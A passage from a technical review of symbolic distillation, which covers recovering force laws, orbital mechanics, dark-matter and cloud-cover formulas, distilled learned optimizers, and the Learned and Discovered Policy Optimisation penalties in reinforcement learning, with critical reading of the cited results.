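| Force | Dimensions | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
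|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 2 | 0.016, no | 0.947, yes | 0.004, no | 0.185, no |
| Charge | 3 | 0.013, no | 0.980, yes | 0.002, no | 0.425, no |
| 1/r | 2 | 0.000, no | 1.000, yes | 1.000, yes | 0.796, yes |
| 1/r | 3 | 0.000, no | 1.000, yes | 1.000, yes | 0.332, yes |
| 1/r² | 2 | 0.004, no | 0.993, yes | 0.990, yes | 0.770, no |
| 1/r² | 3 | 0.002, no | 0.994, yes | 0.977, yes | 0.214, no |
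| Spring | 2 | 0.032, no | 1.000, yes | 1.000, yes | 0.883, yes |
| Spring | 3 | 0.036, no | 0.995, yes | 1.000, yes | 0.214, yes |

The bottleneck worked in all eight cases, L1 in six, KL in four and the standard network in none.

On two-dimensional springs, the standard network predicted about as well as the constrained ones, with an error of 0.047 against 0.046 for the bottleneck network and 0.045 for the L1 network. But only the constrained networks had messages that matched the force. On two-dimensional charges, the L1 network predicted about as well as the bottleneck network (an error of 52 against 50), but its messages had almost no relationship to the force. A network's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone can read the law out of it.

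The KL results are harder to interpret. The search succeeded on three-dimensional springs, where the fit was poor, and failed on the two-dimensional 1/r² force, where the fit was much better. However, Cranmer and colleagues also print a failed formula for KL on three-dimensional springs, 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz, which has the wrong dependence on distance. The disagreement may arise because they used Schmidt and Lipson's program, Eureqa, for the printed formulas and PySR for the table.

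For the 1/r force in two dimensions, the search found the formula −15.6 m₂Δx/r², which had an average error of 7.93. Adding a Δy term gave (4.59 m₂Δy − 15.5 m₂Δx)/r² and reduced the error to 0.47. Longer formulas reduced it only to 0.38, so choosing the formula with the largest drop in error per unit of complexity gives the correct law.

Cranmer and colleagues also ran Eureqa directly on the raw data, without a network. The data came from a six-particle simulation with a 1/r² force, where the correct formula for one particle's acceleration is a sum of five terms. Even if the program received only masses and two-dimensional positions, it would have 18 inputs. The equation it returned for the acceleration of particle 2 fitted badly. It used coordinates of particles 1, 4 and 6 but left out the position of particle 2 itself, which is needed to calculate the distances. Because the trained network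 separates the pairwise force from the sum, the search on its messages needed only seven inputs in two dimensions.

In another version, the message network output a single number for each pair, which the researchers treated as an energy. In classical mechanics, the slopes of a system's total energy determine its motion. Because the output was a single number, it had no components to mix. For charged particles, the search returned 0.0019 q₁q₂/r, which has the correct form, plus terms that depended only on the charges. Those terms don't affect the motion, because the charges stay constant.

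### Finding the right message length

To use the bottleneck, the researcher must know how many numbers the message should have. This is easy for forces in ordinary space, but for less familiar data the right number may be unknown.

Tan and colleagues tried pruning instead. Their messages started with 100 numbers. Until about two-thirds of the way through training, they repeatedly set to zero the numbers that varied least across 10,240 sample points. They tested this on four forces in two dimensions, so each network ended with two message numbers to distill. The table shows how many of those two numbers gave a formula of the right form.

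| Force | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/r | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/r² | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Spring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Pruning did as well as the bottleneck, and its prediction errors were similar. The scoring was lenient, since a formula still counted if it contained only one of the two directions or had a small constant added to a term. One successful formula for charges was

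q₁q₂(Δx − 0.033) / ((r + 0.036) r²) + 0.086,

which has no Δy term.

Tan and colleagues present pruning as a way to avoid needing to know the system's dimension in advance. But they also describe shrinking the message until its length matches that dimension, and it isn't clear how to decide when to stop pruning without knowing it. A stopping rule based on prediction error might work, but these experiments don't show that it does.

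The two studies also got different results with the KL penalty. In 2020, it recovered the 1/r force but failed on 1/r², and in 2026 it did the reverse. The 2026 KL networks also predicted poorly, with an error of 15.4 on the 1/r force compared with 0.25 for the bottleneck. The KL penalty seems sensitive to training details, and a researcher who didn't know the true law would have no easy way to tell a good run from a bad one.

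### The solar system

In simulations like these, the network receives every particle's mass, but astronomers had to infer the masses of the planets from their motion. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) tried to recover both the masses and the law of gravity from the orbits of 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets, and every moon heavier than 10^18 kilograms.

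"Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning" uses positions and velocities at 30-minute intervals from NASA's HORIZONS system, covering 1980 to 2013. The network was trained on the first 30 years, roughly one orbit of Saturn, and tested on the last three. The paper describes the data as observations, but HORIZONS supplies calculated positions. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory produces them by solving equations of motion that already include gravity and adjusting the solution to fit observations. The data are much closer to the real solar system than a toy simulation is, but they were calculated using Newton's law with small corrections.

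The network gave each body one adjustable number as its mass. A message network took the displacement between two bodies and their two masses and output a three-dimensional vector. The researchers built in Newton's second law by adding up the vectors acting on each body and dividing by its mass to get the acceleration. They also built in the third law by computing one vector for each pair and using its negative for the other body.

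These choices left no node network to unscramble a mixture, so the message had to be the force itself, apart from an overall scale. Setting the Sun's mass to 1 fixed that scale. Random rotations of the data during training kept the network from treating the plane of the planets as special, and logarithms handled the enormous range of distances and forces. The network still had to learn how the force depends on the masses and the distance.

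Its acceleration predictions for the next step had a relative error of about 0.2 per cent. When the researchers used these predictions to simulate whole orbits, the results drifted from the true orbits after several months.

They then ran PySR on 500 recorded inputs and outputs of the message network, allowing only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Of more than 100 million candidates, the highest-scoring formula was

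F = −G M₁M₂ r⃗ / r³,

where r⃗ is the displacement. This is Newton's law of gravitation, and the search also found a value of G close to the true one. Orbits simulated with this formula were more accurate than those from the network that supplied the data for it.

The masses were less accurate at first, with an average error of 9.1 per cent. Lemos and colleagues then replaced the message network with the formula and fitted the masses again, which cut the error to 1.6 per cent. With the new masses, the simulated orbits were as good as those from Newton's law with the correct masses.

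The largest errors were for bodies that barely affect anything else, such as the small moons Phoebe, Hyperion and Nereid. This is expected from physics, because a body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration and can only be inferred from its pull on other bodies. So a better network would not help much with these moons.

Lemos and colleagues say their result depended on the assumptions they built in, particularly Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry. Their experiment therefore recovered the law of gravitation with the rest of Newtonian mechanics already in place, which Newton had to work out as well. This is still useful, since scientists looking for a new force usually know a lot of mechanics. But without such constraints, a network can predict orbits well and contain no single force law, as in the work by Vafa and others mentioned earlier.

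### Exact solutions from ten data points

In their experiments with physics-informed networks, Tan and colleagues supplied even more of the answer by giving each network the governing equation as well as ten data points. They then generated 5,000 points from each network for the search for a formula.

| System | True solution | Distilled formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heat flow | e^(−1.974t) sin(πx) | e^(−1.981t) sin(3.144x) |
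| Travelling wave | sin(πx) cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x) cos(2.105t) |
| Damped oscillator | about 1.005 e^(−2t) cos(19.90t − 0.100) | e^(−2.000t) cos(19.625t) |

In each of the heat and wave experiments, Tan and colleagues had the network estimate one physical constant. The distilled formulas were slightly more accurate than the network in both cases. For the rate at which heat spreads, the true value was 0.200, the network estimated 0.196, and the formula implied 0.201. For the wave speed, the true value was 0.670, the network estimated 0.666, and the formula implied 0.670.

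The oscillator was a harder test because the ten points covered only a little more than one swing, and the network had to extend the motion over the remaining time. It could do this because the researchers had given it the full equation of motion, including the constants. The formula has the right shape and fits well, but it leaves out the small timing shift of −0.100. Its frequency, 19.625, is also about 1.4 per cent below the physical frequency, which partly makes up for the missing shift.

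An ordinary network with the same architecture, trained on the same ten points without the governing equations, made much worse predictions in all three cases, so most of the accuracy came from the equations.

### A chaotic system in disguise

The Lorenz system is a set of three equations, originally a simplified model of air currents:

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − 2.7z.

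It is chaotic, so two nearly identical starting points soon lead to very different paths. Tan and colleagues simulated one long path and hid the three variables by replacing them with ten new ones, each a random weighted sum of the originals. A model then had to predict how fast the ten variables were changing.

This is the model described earlier, with a small teacher network between two outer layers. The first layer compressed the ten numbers to three, and PySR fitted a formula to each of the teacher network's three outputs, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

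On the later half of the path used for training, the network was more accurate than the formulas, with an average squared error of 8.2 compared with 15.7. Retraining the outer layers around the formulas reduced their error to 12.7. All three errors were far below the variance of the data, about 8,600. But on the 200 new paths, the formulas did better than the network even without retraining. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had fitted quirks of its one training path.

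The formulas found by the search trace out the Lorenz system's well-known two-lobed shape, but they look nothing like the Lorenz equations above. This is partly because the model learned its own three coordinates, each a weighted sum of the originals, just as the messages in the particle experiments were weighted sums.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the Lorenz equations never multiply more than two variables together, and rewriting them in terms of weighted sums of the variables can't change that. Two of the three distilled formulas contain products of three, such as 0.01 × x₁ × x₂², which must come from errors in the network or the search. So the distilled formulas were not the true law, although they predicted better than the network.

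### A new formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known answer. Dark matter makes up about 85 per cent of the matter in the universe and gathers in clumps called halos. They wanted to predict how much denser than average the surroundings of each halo are (its overdensity) from the positions, velocities and masses of nearby halos.

Their data came from a simulation containing 215,854 halos. They linked halos within 50 distance units of each other, where one unit is about 3 million light years, and trained a graph network with the L1 penalty. Of the 100 numbers in each message, only one varied noticeably. They fitted formulas to this number and to the node network, combined them, and refitted the constants to the simulation data. The result was

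overdensity of halo i = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ),

eᵢ = sum over other halos j of (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆ × distance)^C₇),

where M is a halo's mass and the Cs are fitted constants.

| Formula | Fitted constants | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every halo | 1 | 0.421 |
| Hand-made, using total mass within 20 units | 3 | 0.121 |
| Distilled, without masses | 7 | 0.120 |
| Distilled, with masses | 7 | 0.0882 |

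The distilled formula's error was 27 per cent lower than that of the hand-made one, which has fewer constants. Cranmer and colleagues wrote the hand-made formula themselves, based on an idea in the literature, and chose its radius of 20. The distilled formula therefore beats a reasonable first attempt, but a cosmologist who spent a month on the problem might have got the error below the hand-made formula's 0.121.

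The version without masses uses the halos' speeds instead and does about as well as the hand-made formula, which needs masses. This could be useful because astronomers can observe velocities more directly than masses. Cranmer and colleagues suggest that speed is a proxy for mass, since heavier halos pull their neighbors along faster.

Cranmer and colleagues describe the main formula as scaling inversely with distance, so that nearer halos matter more, but the fitted constants suggest a more abrupt change. The exponent on distance, C₇, is 20.3, so a neighbor's influence is almost constant up to a certain distance and then drops sharply. Moving a halo from 20 per cent inside that distance to 25 per cent outside it cuts its influence by a factor of about 90. The hand-made formula has a similar cutoff, but in the distilled formula the search found the radius. The distilled formula also divides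 by a term that grows with the halo's own mass, while the hand-made one multiplies by such a term. Cranmer and colleagues left the interpretation of these differences to later work.

They reported the network's own error for a separate test, in which they removed the densest 20 per cent of halos and repeated the whole process on the rest. The search returned a formula of the same form.

| | Error on training data | Error on the densest halos |
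|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Distilled formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network was more accurate than the formula on the kind of halo it had trained on. On the densest halos, its error more than doubled, while the formula's rose by only a tenth. Neither the network's training nor the search for the formula had used those halos, so this is probably the best evidence from the dark-matter work that the formula captured something real, though it is one test on one simulation.

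### A new formula for cloud cover

Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes typically 50 to 100 kilometers wide, much larger than most clouds. They need a rule that estimates how much of each box is cloudy from average conditions such as humidity. In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023) looked for a better rule using simulations with boxes of about 2.5 kilometers, whose output they averaged over 80-kilometer boxes.

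The researchers fitted the equation to the simulation's output rather than a network's, so this isn't symbolic distillation in the strict sense. They used neural networks to choose the inputs. Starting with none, they tried each of 24 candidates, kept the one that most improved a network's predictions, and repeated. The first five chosen were relative humidity, cloud ice, cloud water, temperature, and how quickly humidity changes with height. They gave these to PySR, which in their experience could make use of only five or six inputs.

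They also wrote down seven physical requirements. Cloud cover must be between 0 and 100 per cent, for example, and it must not fall when humidity rises. When they checked their data in small regions, the humidity rule always held. The similar rules for cloud water, cloud ice and temperature held in only about three-quarters of the regions on average. From about 600 candidate equations, they selected ones that were accurate, readable, and consistent with most of the requirements, so human judgment played a large part in the final choice.

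The equation that Grundner and colleagues prefer has 11 fitted constants and explains 94 per cent of the variance in cloud cover. They call this comparable to neural networks, which is generous. The equation's typical error was about 10 percentage points of cloud cover, compared with 5.5 for a network with all 24 inputs (average squared errors of 104 and 30.5).

Grundner and colleagues applied the equation to ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that is closer to real observations than the simulation is. The largest amounts of cloud ice in ERA5 were twice those in the simulation. After they adjusted the constants on a small number of samples, the equation transferred to ERA5 better than the other leading schemes they tested.

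These scores come from stored data. In a running climate model, cloud cover changes how much sunlight reaches the ground, which changes the temperature and humidity that the equation takes as inputs at later steps. As with a distilled optimizer, small errors could accumulate and push the model towards the wrong climate.

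## Can a learned optimizer be replaced by a formula?

Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to distill learned optimizers. Most of their formulas trained a small network nearly as well as the teacher networks did. Nobody seems to have published a similar test on the much larger learned optimizers that came later.

### Training an optimizer

At each step t, a learned optimizer changes a parameter x by the rule

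xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − g(zₜ, φ),

where zₜ is what the optimizer receives about that parameter, such as recent gradients, and φ stands for the optimizer's own weights. Meta-training alternates between an inner loop, in which the optimizer trains a sample network, and an outer loop, which adjusts φ to reduce the summed error.

The outer adjustment takes a lot of memory. Changing φ alters the first update, which alters the gradient at the second step, and so on to the end of the run. To trace this chain backwards, the computer must keep intermediate values from every step. The recurrent optimizer of Andrychowicz and colleagues keeps 80 numbers per parameter. At four bytes per number, a network with 23.5 million parameters needs about 7.5 gigabytes per step, or 150 gigabytes over 20 steps.

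Researchers therefore trained recurrent optimizers on tiny networks and for short runs, 20 steps in that case. Real training takes thousands of steps, and an optimizer trained only on short runs may favor quick early progress over a good final result.

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, avoided the backward calculation by using evolution strategies, which add random noise to φ, run the inner loop, and move φ in the directions that gave lower errors. The method allowed inner runs of 240 to 360 steps at first and longer ones later, but training used 1,024 multi-core processors and about 6,000 tasks.

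### From a recurrent network to a formula

For their first demonstration, Zheng and colleagues trained the optimizer of Andrychowicz and colleagues on several small networks that recognized handwritten digits. This optimizer is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next. Its output depends on that memory as well as the current gradient, so a table of gradients and updates cannot fully describe it.

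Instead of the LSTM's memory, Zheng and colleagues gave their search program the current gradient and the 19 before it, all rescaled to have the same variance. The program could use 13 operators. Eight were the building blocks of ordinary optimizers, such as multiplication, division, squares and square roots. The other five, such as tanh and erfc, bend or flatten large values, as the LSTM's components do. The search used 5,000 samples and took about five hours on an ordinary processor.

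One of the resulting formulas was

update = 0.013 e^(−0.835 asinh(t)) × (erfc(sinh(gₜ) + Σ cᵢ tanh(gₜ₋ᵢ)) − 1),

where gₜ is the gradient at step t, the sum runs from i = 0 to 19, and the c's are fitted constants.

The first factor is a step size that shrinks over time. Since asinh(t) is close to ln(2t), the factor is roughly 0.013/(2t)^0.835. It equals 0.0062 at step 1, 0.0011 at step 10 and 0.00016 at step 100.

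The function erfc falls smoothly from 2 to 0 as its input rises. Subtracting 1 gives a number between −1 and 1 with the opposite sign to the input, so the parameter moves against the gradient. The update is also clipped, meaning it can't exceed the step size however large the gradients are.

The sum over past gradients resembles momentum, a standard technique that adds a fading average of earlier gradients to the current one. Momentum keeps updates moving in a consistent direction when individual gradients are noisy.

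Earlier work found the same three features without fitting a formula. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and Metz (2020) analyzed the internal dynamics of optimizers trained on four tasks and found momentum, clipping and learning-rate schedules, as well as step sizes that adapt to the gradients. This agreement makes it more likely that the features in the distilled formula are real.

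The details of the formula are less reliable. When Zheng and colleagues trained the same LSTM design on other problems, the formulas fit its output with an R² of only 0.46 on one problem and 0.54 on another, so they missed about half of the variation. The formulas also differed in form. One looked like plain gradient descent with an extra term that depended on whether the last two gradients had the same sign. Another, from a third problem, looked like Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based.

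The LSTMs may have learned different rules on different problems, but the fits are so loose that it is hard to tell. When Zheng and colleagues repeated one of the searches without the hyperbolic functions, R² fell only from 0.54 to 0.53, but the new formula used eight past and present gradients inside its square root instead of four.

### Recovering known optimizers

Zheng and colleagues also ran the search on optimizers whose rules they knew. They recorded gradients from training ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 23.5 million parameters, and computed the updates each optimizer would have made from those gradients.

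For plain gradient descent, the search returned the exact rule, −0.01gₜ, in 49 seconds. For momentum with a decay of 0.6, each past gradient should count 0.6 times as much as the one after it. The search found weights close to these:

| Steps back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.216 | 0.130 | 0.078 | 0.047 |
| Recovered weight | 1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.12 | about 0.05 | about 0.05 |

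The last two weights come from a single term, 0.05 asinh(gₜ₋₅ + gₜ₋₆), which is approximately 0.05(gₜ₋₅ + gₜ₋₆) when the gradients are small. The formula omits all older gradients and has an R² of 0.97.

This is a good approximation but not an exact recovery. Written as a program, momentum is one line, m = g + 0.6m, and stores one number per parameter. A formula whose only input is a window of gradients can't use its own previous output, so it has to list each gradient's weight separately. Someone who knows optimizers would recognize the weights as powers of 0.6, but the search doesn't find that pattern.

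A formula can score well and still have the wrong form. For an invented rule containing e^(gₜ₋₄), the search replaced the exponential with 1 + gₜ₋₄ and had an R² of 0.98. The two expressions are almost equal for small gradients (1.105 and 1.1 when gₜ₋₄ is 0.1) but not for large ones (7.4 and 3 when gₜ₋₄ is 2).

Adam was the hardest case. It divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. The recovered formula had this overall shape but contained extra asinh terms that Adam's rule lacks, and its R² was 0.89. In a later test on gradients from two small problems, R² for Adam was only 0.25 and 0.31. Zheng and colleagues call the scores in that test high and say they prove a reliable fit, which is wrong for Adam and for the LSTM.

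The 20-gradient window is part of the difficulty. If both of Adam's averages decay by a factor of 0.9 per step, 12 per cent of their weight lies on gradients more than 20 steps old (0.9^20 = 0.12). The usual decay for the squared gradients is 0.999, which puts 98 per cent of the weight outside the window, so no formula restricted to the last 20 gradients could reproduce that average exactly.

### Performance after distillation

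Zheng and colleagues then ran the distilled formulas as optimizers. They trained the teacher networks on a small digit classifier and tested both the networks and the formulas on a deeper one.

One family of teachers is the LSTM that receives raw gradients. The other, called RP, receives quantities that already contain running averages, including the update that Adam would have made. The table shows the loss after training, where lower is better, and two measures that the next part explains.

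| Teacher network | Loss with network | Loss with formula | Temporal perception field | Mapping complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, improved training | 0.19 ± 0.16 | 0.33 ± 0.19 | 27.4 | 220.6 |
| RP | 0.12 ± 0.07 | 0.14 ± 0.09 | 5.3, 2.4 | 104.7 |
| RP, improved training | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 5.7, 3.1 | 121.4 |
| Small RP | 0.09 ± 0.05 | 0.10 ± 0.06 | 5.5, 2.2 | 80.3 |
| Small RP, extra inputs | 0.08 ± 0.05 | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 4.6, 2.0, 4.1 | 67.0 |

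The formula did worse than its teacher in all five rows. For the RP family the gap was 0.01 or 0.02, much smaller than the spread between runs, so no single RP row is enough to show that distillation made performance worse. The gap was in the same direction every time, though, and the LSTM's formula had a loss about 70 per cent higher than its teacher's.

The RP networks were also much easier to fit, with an R² of 0.93 or 0.94 on the small problems, probably because of their inputs. These include running averages, each of which summarizes a long history in one number, so the formula doesn't have to compute them from a window of past values. The formulas for these networks are simple partly because people had already designed those averages by hand.

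### Two measures of what an optimizer learned

Zheng and colleagues proposed two numbers for comparing learned optimizers, both calculated from the distilled formula.

The temporal perception field is the average age, in steps, of the gradients that the formula uses, weighted by the size of their coefficients:

Σ i|cᵢ| / Σ |cᵢ|.

Plain gradient descent uses only the current gradient, so its average gradient age is 0. For momentum with decay β, the average age is β/(1 − β), which is 1.5 for β = 0.6 and 9 for β = 0.9. In a 20-step window the oldest gradient has age 19, so the average can't be higher than 19. The table's figures of 27.4, and 25.2 for the LSTM with its original training, must come from a longer window or a different calculation.

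Mapping complexity is the complexity of the simplest formula that matches the network within a chosen error. It is meant to measure how complicated the learned rule is, regardless of the network's size.

Both numbers depend heavily on what counts as an input. Zheng and colleagues estimate the mapping complexity of momentum as i²/2, where i is the number of steps it takes for a gradient's weight to fall to 0.05. With a decay of 0.9, i is about 28 and the complexity is about 400, nearly twice that of the most complex learned optimizer in the table. Yet momentum is one of the simplest optimizers in use. Adam has a complexity of 1 if its running average counts as an input. The measure is therefore useful only for comparing optimizers with the same inputs.

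Zheng and colleagues suggest that, in such optimizers, a longer temporal perception field goes with faster training. Their evidence is two pairs of networks, but the networks in each pair also differed in training method. They also suggest that less complex rules transfer better to new problems, after some tuning.

Mapping complexity did have one practical use. Because the RP network had a fairly simple formula, the researchers cut its LSTM from two layers to one. The smaller network's average loss was 0.09, compared with 0.12 before. The difference is within the spread, but the smaller network was at least no worse.

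### The ResNet-50 result

In the paper's best-known result, the distilled formula trained ResNet-50 to 95.40 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The best of 12 settings of ordinary gradient descent with momentum reached 95.31 per cent.

The teacher was the small RP network with extra inputs. Zheng and colleagues trained it for about three minutes on a mathematical function with ten variables, then distilled it into

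update = −Σ Wᵢⱼ γ tanh(zᵢ,ₜ₋ⱼ / γ).

Here i runs over the three kinds of input and j over past steps. The function γ tanh(z/γ) is almost equal to z when z is small and levels off at γ when z is large, so the formula is a weighted sum of clipped inputs. The formula's R² against the teacher network was 0.88.

They then kept the formula's form and tuned its coefficients, W and γ, by training ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, which is also the test task. The table shows the accuracy before and after tuning for teachers trained on three different problems.

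| Teacher trained on | RP formula, before | RP formula, after | LSTM formula, before | LSTM formula, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-variable function | 91.3 | 95.4 | 13.4 | 10.0 |
| Digit classifier | 93.8 | 95.3 | 70.0 | 70.7 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 94.4 | 95.5 | 83.2 | 84.5 |

Before tuning, the distilled formula behind the headline result reached 91.3 per cent, four points below the best gradient-descent setting. Tuning raised it to 95.40 per cent. This shows that the formula's shape was a good starting point for tuning, but gives little evidence of whether distillation preserved what the teacher network had learned. A direct test would need the teacher's accuracy on ResNet-50, and Zheng and colleagues left out the recurrent optimizers, which needed too much memory, from this comparison.

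The 91.3 per cent reached without tuning is still impressive for a rule learned from ten variables. The formulas distilled from the raw-gradient LSTM did far worse on the same task, and one did no better than guessing among ten categories. Much of the RP formula's success probably comes from its Adam-like inputs, which would train a ResNet reasonably well on their own.

The lead over gradient descent is also small, at 0.09 percentage points, or nine of the 10,000 test images. Zheng and colleagues also chose the formula's complexity partly by its performance. A formula of complexity 10 reached 93.5 per cent on this task, one of complexity 100 reached 95.4, and one of complexity 200 reached only 12.0, so the longest formula can be a poor choice.

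The paper also reports that the formula beat most hand-designed optimizers on ResNet-152, a larger network, and on MobileNetV2, which has a different design. With its coefficients fixed, the formula beat AdamW on all six language tasks tested with BERT, a text-processing network. On the task of classifying sentiment as positive or negative, it scored 91.5 per cent and AdamW scored 89.2. But both optimizers used a learning rate of 0.0005, roughly ten times what people normally use to fine-tune BERT, so AdamW was probably performing well below its best.

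The formula's memory advantage is smaller than Zheng and colleagues suggest when they call its overhead negligible. A formula that uses three inputs over 20 steps has to store up to 60 numbers per parameter, compared with 80 for the original LSTM and two for AdamW. Still, Zheng's team tuned the formula on ResNet-50 with under 30 gigabytes of memory.

### What has changed since 2022

Recent learned optimizers are quite different from earlier ones. Several build on a 2022 design that Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) describe in *Celo2*. For each parameter, this design takes in 39 numbers, including the gradient, running averages over several time scales, statistics for the row and column of the weight matrix, and 11 numbers that track progress through training. A network with only 197 weights turns these into an update. The paper's own optimizer, also called Celo2, leaves out the progress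 numbers.

More inputs make a formula harder to find. By the earlier count for formulas with five leaves, going from 20 inputs to 39 multiplies the number of candidates by about 28. But the network has no memory, because the running averages hold all the history, so distilling it would be ordinary curve fitting, without the window that caused trouble for Adam.

Replacing the network with a formula would save little memory or time, however. The version of Celo2 without its extra matrix step takes the same time per training step as Adam. It stores about five numbers per parameter, compared with Adam's three, counting the parameter itself in both cases. Almost all of this memory holds running averages, so a formula would save memory only if it needed fewer of them.

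The largest learned optimizer, VeLO, is harder to distill. It computes updates with a bank of small networks, and an LSTM for each block of weights determines how those networks are combined (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025, *Celo*). The LSTM takes in the training loss and statistics for the whole block, so the update to one parameter depends on much more than that parameter's gradients. VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months to meta-train.

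Nobody seems to have published a distillation of VeLO or of any other learned optimizer of that scale. In their 2025 survey of earlier work, Goldie and colleagues cite only two papers on distilling learned optimizers, the one by Zheng and colleagues and a 2024 paper by Song and co-authors. Goldie and colleagues worked on optimizers for reinforcement learning, which raise additional problems.

Other researchers search for update rules directly, an approach that *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) traces back to 1994. Finkelstein and Brum (2026), in *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules*, built formulas from the components of existing optimizers and tested each by training a tiny network for ten passes over the data. In 25 of 30 cases, they found a rule that beat the best tuned standard optimizer, and the overall error in those cases was 44 per cent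 lower. But they searched separately for each case, and the winning rules had no common form. Rules chosen after ten passes may also do badly over a thousand.

In *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026) looked for rules that update each layer using only information from nearby layers, unlike standard training, which passes error signals back through the whole network. They wrote down a library of simple products of a layer's inputs, weights and outputs, and used gradients to learn a coefficient for each product instead of searching over formula shapes. The method resembles SINDy, but it optimizes training performance instead of a fitting error. On single rows of pixels from handwritten digits, their rule reached 67 per cent accuracy, compared with 71 for standard training and 63 when the first layer stayed fixed. The rule is readable,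 but it has only worked on very small networks.

The main doubt about direct search is whether the rules it finds still work at full scale. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers for language models, recommends testing any optimizer discovered on small tasks especially carefully across model sizes.

Celo2 has done well on that test. Its developers meta-trained it for 4.5 GPU-hours on images of 8 × 8 pixels, and it then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They also compared it with Muon, a hand-designed optimizer that rebalances each matrix of momentum values so that a few directions don't dominate the update. One variant of Celo2 is identical to Muon except that it rebalances its network's output instead of the momentum. Muon is therefore in effect this variant with the network replaced by a one-line formula, the one for momentum. On a language model with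 124 million parameters, the Celo2 variant reached a final loss of 3.3559 and Muon reached 3.3564.

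## Can learned loss functions and reinforcement-learning optimizers be replaced by formulas?

Researchers found the best-known formula for a learned part of reinforcement learning by plotting a small network's behavior and writing a formula to describe it. Automated search has since found a formula that matches a similar network, whose output depends on two numbers, but the search did badly on an optimizer with 8 inputs and failed on one with 20.

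### What makes a penalty valid

The two-input network is a drift function, which uses the probability ratio r and the advantage A to penalize large policy changes. Training tries to increase the average of r × A − f(r, A) over the actions the agent has taken, where f is the penalty. Without the penalty, the agent would make every action with a positive advantage as likely as possible, even though A is only an estimate based on the old policy.

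The guarantees mentioned earlier come from a theory called mirror learning. Its three conditions are that the penalty is never negative, is zero at r = 1, and has zero slope with respect to r there.

The first two conditions prevent an update from making the policy worse. Staying at the old policy incurs no penalty, so the agent only moves if the gain in advantage is at least as large as the penalty. The third condition prevents the agent from getting stuck. When a better policy exists, a small step towards it brings a gain proportional to the step, while a penalty with zero slope at the old policy initially grows more slowly. Under these conditions, the theory guarantees that each new policy is at least as good as the last and that the policy approaches the best one.

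PPO's penalty meets all three conditions. With ε = 0.2, it is zero for every r between 0.8 and 1.2, so it is flat at r = 1. But a penalty of zero everywhere would also meet the conditions, so meeting them doesn't show that a penalty is useful. The guarantee also assumes that the agent finds the exact best policy at each update, whereas real agents take a few gradient steps on estimated advantages.

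### Learned Policy Optimisation

*Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) replaced PPO's penalty with a small network, producing Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO). The network has one hidden layer of 128 units. Its eight inputs are all computed from the probability ratio r and the advantage A, and include 1 − r, (1 − r)²A and log(r)A.

Lu and colleagues designed the network to meet the three conditions whatever its weights. Every input is zero at r = 1, and the layers add no constants, so the output there is zero too. A final step subtracts 0.000001 and replaces any negative result with zero, so the penalty is never negative. The subtraction also makes the slope zero at r = 1, because the penalty is exactly zero in a tiny interval around that point. Outside that interval, the penalty can rise steeply, so the network meets the third condition only in a technical sense.

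They also added PPO's penalty to the network's output before the final step. Training therefore started close to PPO, and if PPO's penalty had been the best one, the network could have learned to add nothing.

They trained the network with evolution strategies, the method of random changes to the weights that Metz and colleagues used for optimizers. They tested each set of weights by training an agent from scratch to control Ant, a simulated four-legged robot in the physics simulator Brax. Training ran for 672 generations of 32 sets of weights, or about 21,500 agents, and took two days on four graphics processors.

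LPO-Zero, a version of LPO, started from scratch instead of from PPO. It trained for two days on 350 Google TPU chips and still did much worse than LPO. It learned something like PPO's clipping, but only for negative advantages.

### From a picture to a formula

LPO's penalty depends only on r and A, so a two-dimensional plot can show the whole function. Lu and colleagues drew a heat map with r on one axis and A on the other, colored by the slope of the training objective with respect to r. Where the slope is positive, training raises the action's probability, and where it is negative, training lowers it. Lu and colleagues identified two features that contributed most to LPO's performance.

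LPO's feature for bad actions is called rollback. When an action has a negative advantage, PPO lowers its probability until r reaches 1 − ε, then stops. LPO raises the probability again if it falls much further, so the agent keeps trying actions that currently look bad.

The other feature, which they called cautious optimism, applies to actions with a positive advantage. PPO stops pushing their probability up at r = 1 + ε, while LPO continues past that point but less and less strongly. LPO stops soonest for the actions with the most extreme advantages, which may be estimation errors.

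They then wrote a formula with both features and called the resulting algorithm Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO):

f = max(0, (r − 1)A − α tanh((r − 1)A/α)) when A ≥ 0,

f = max(0, log(r)A − β tanh(log(r)A/β)) when A < 0,

with α = 2 and β = 0.6.

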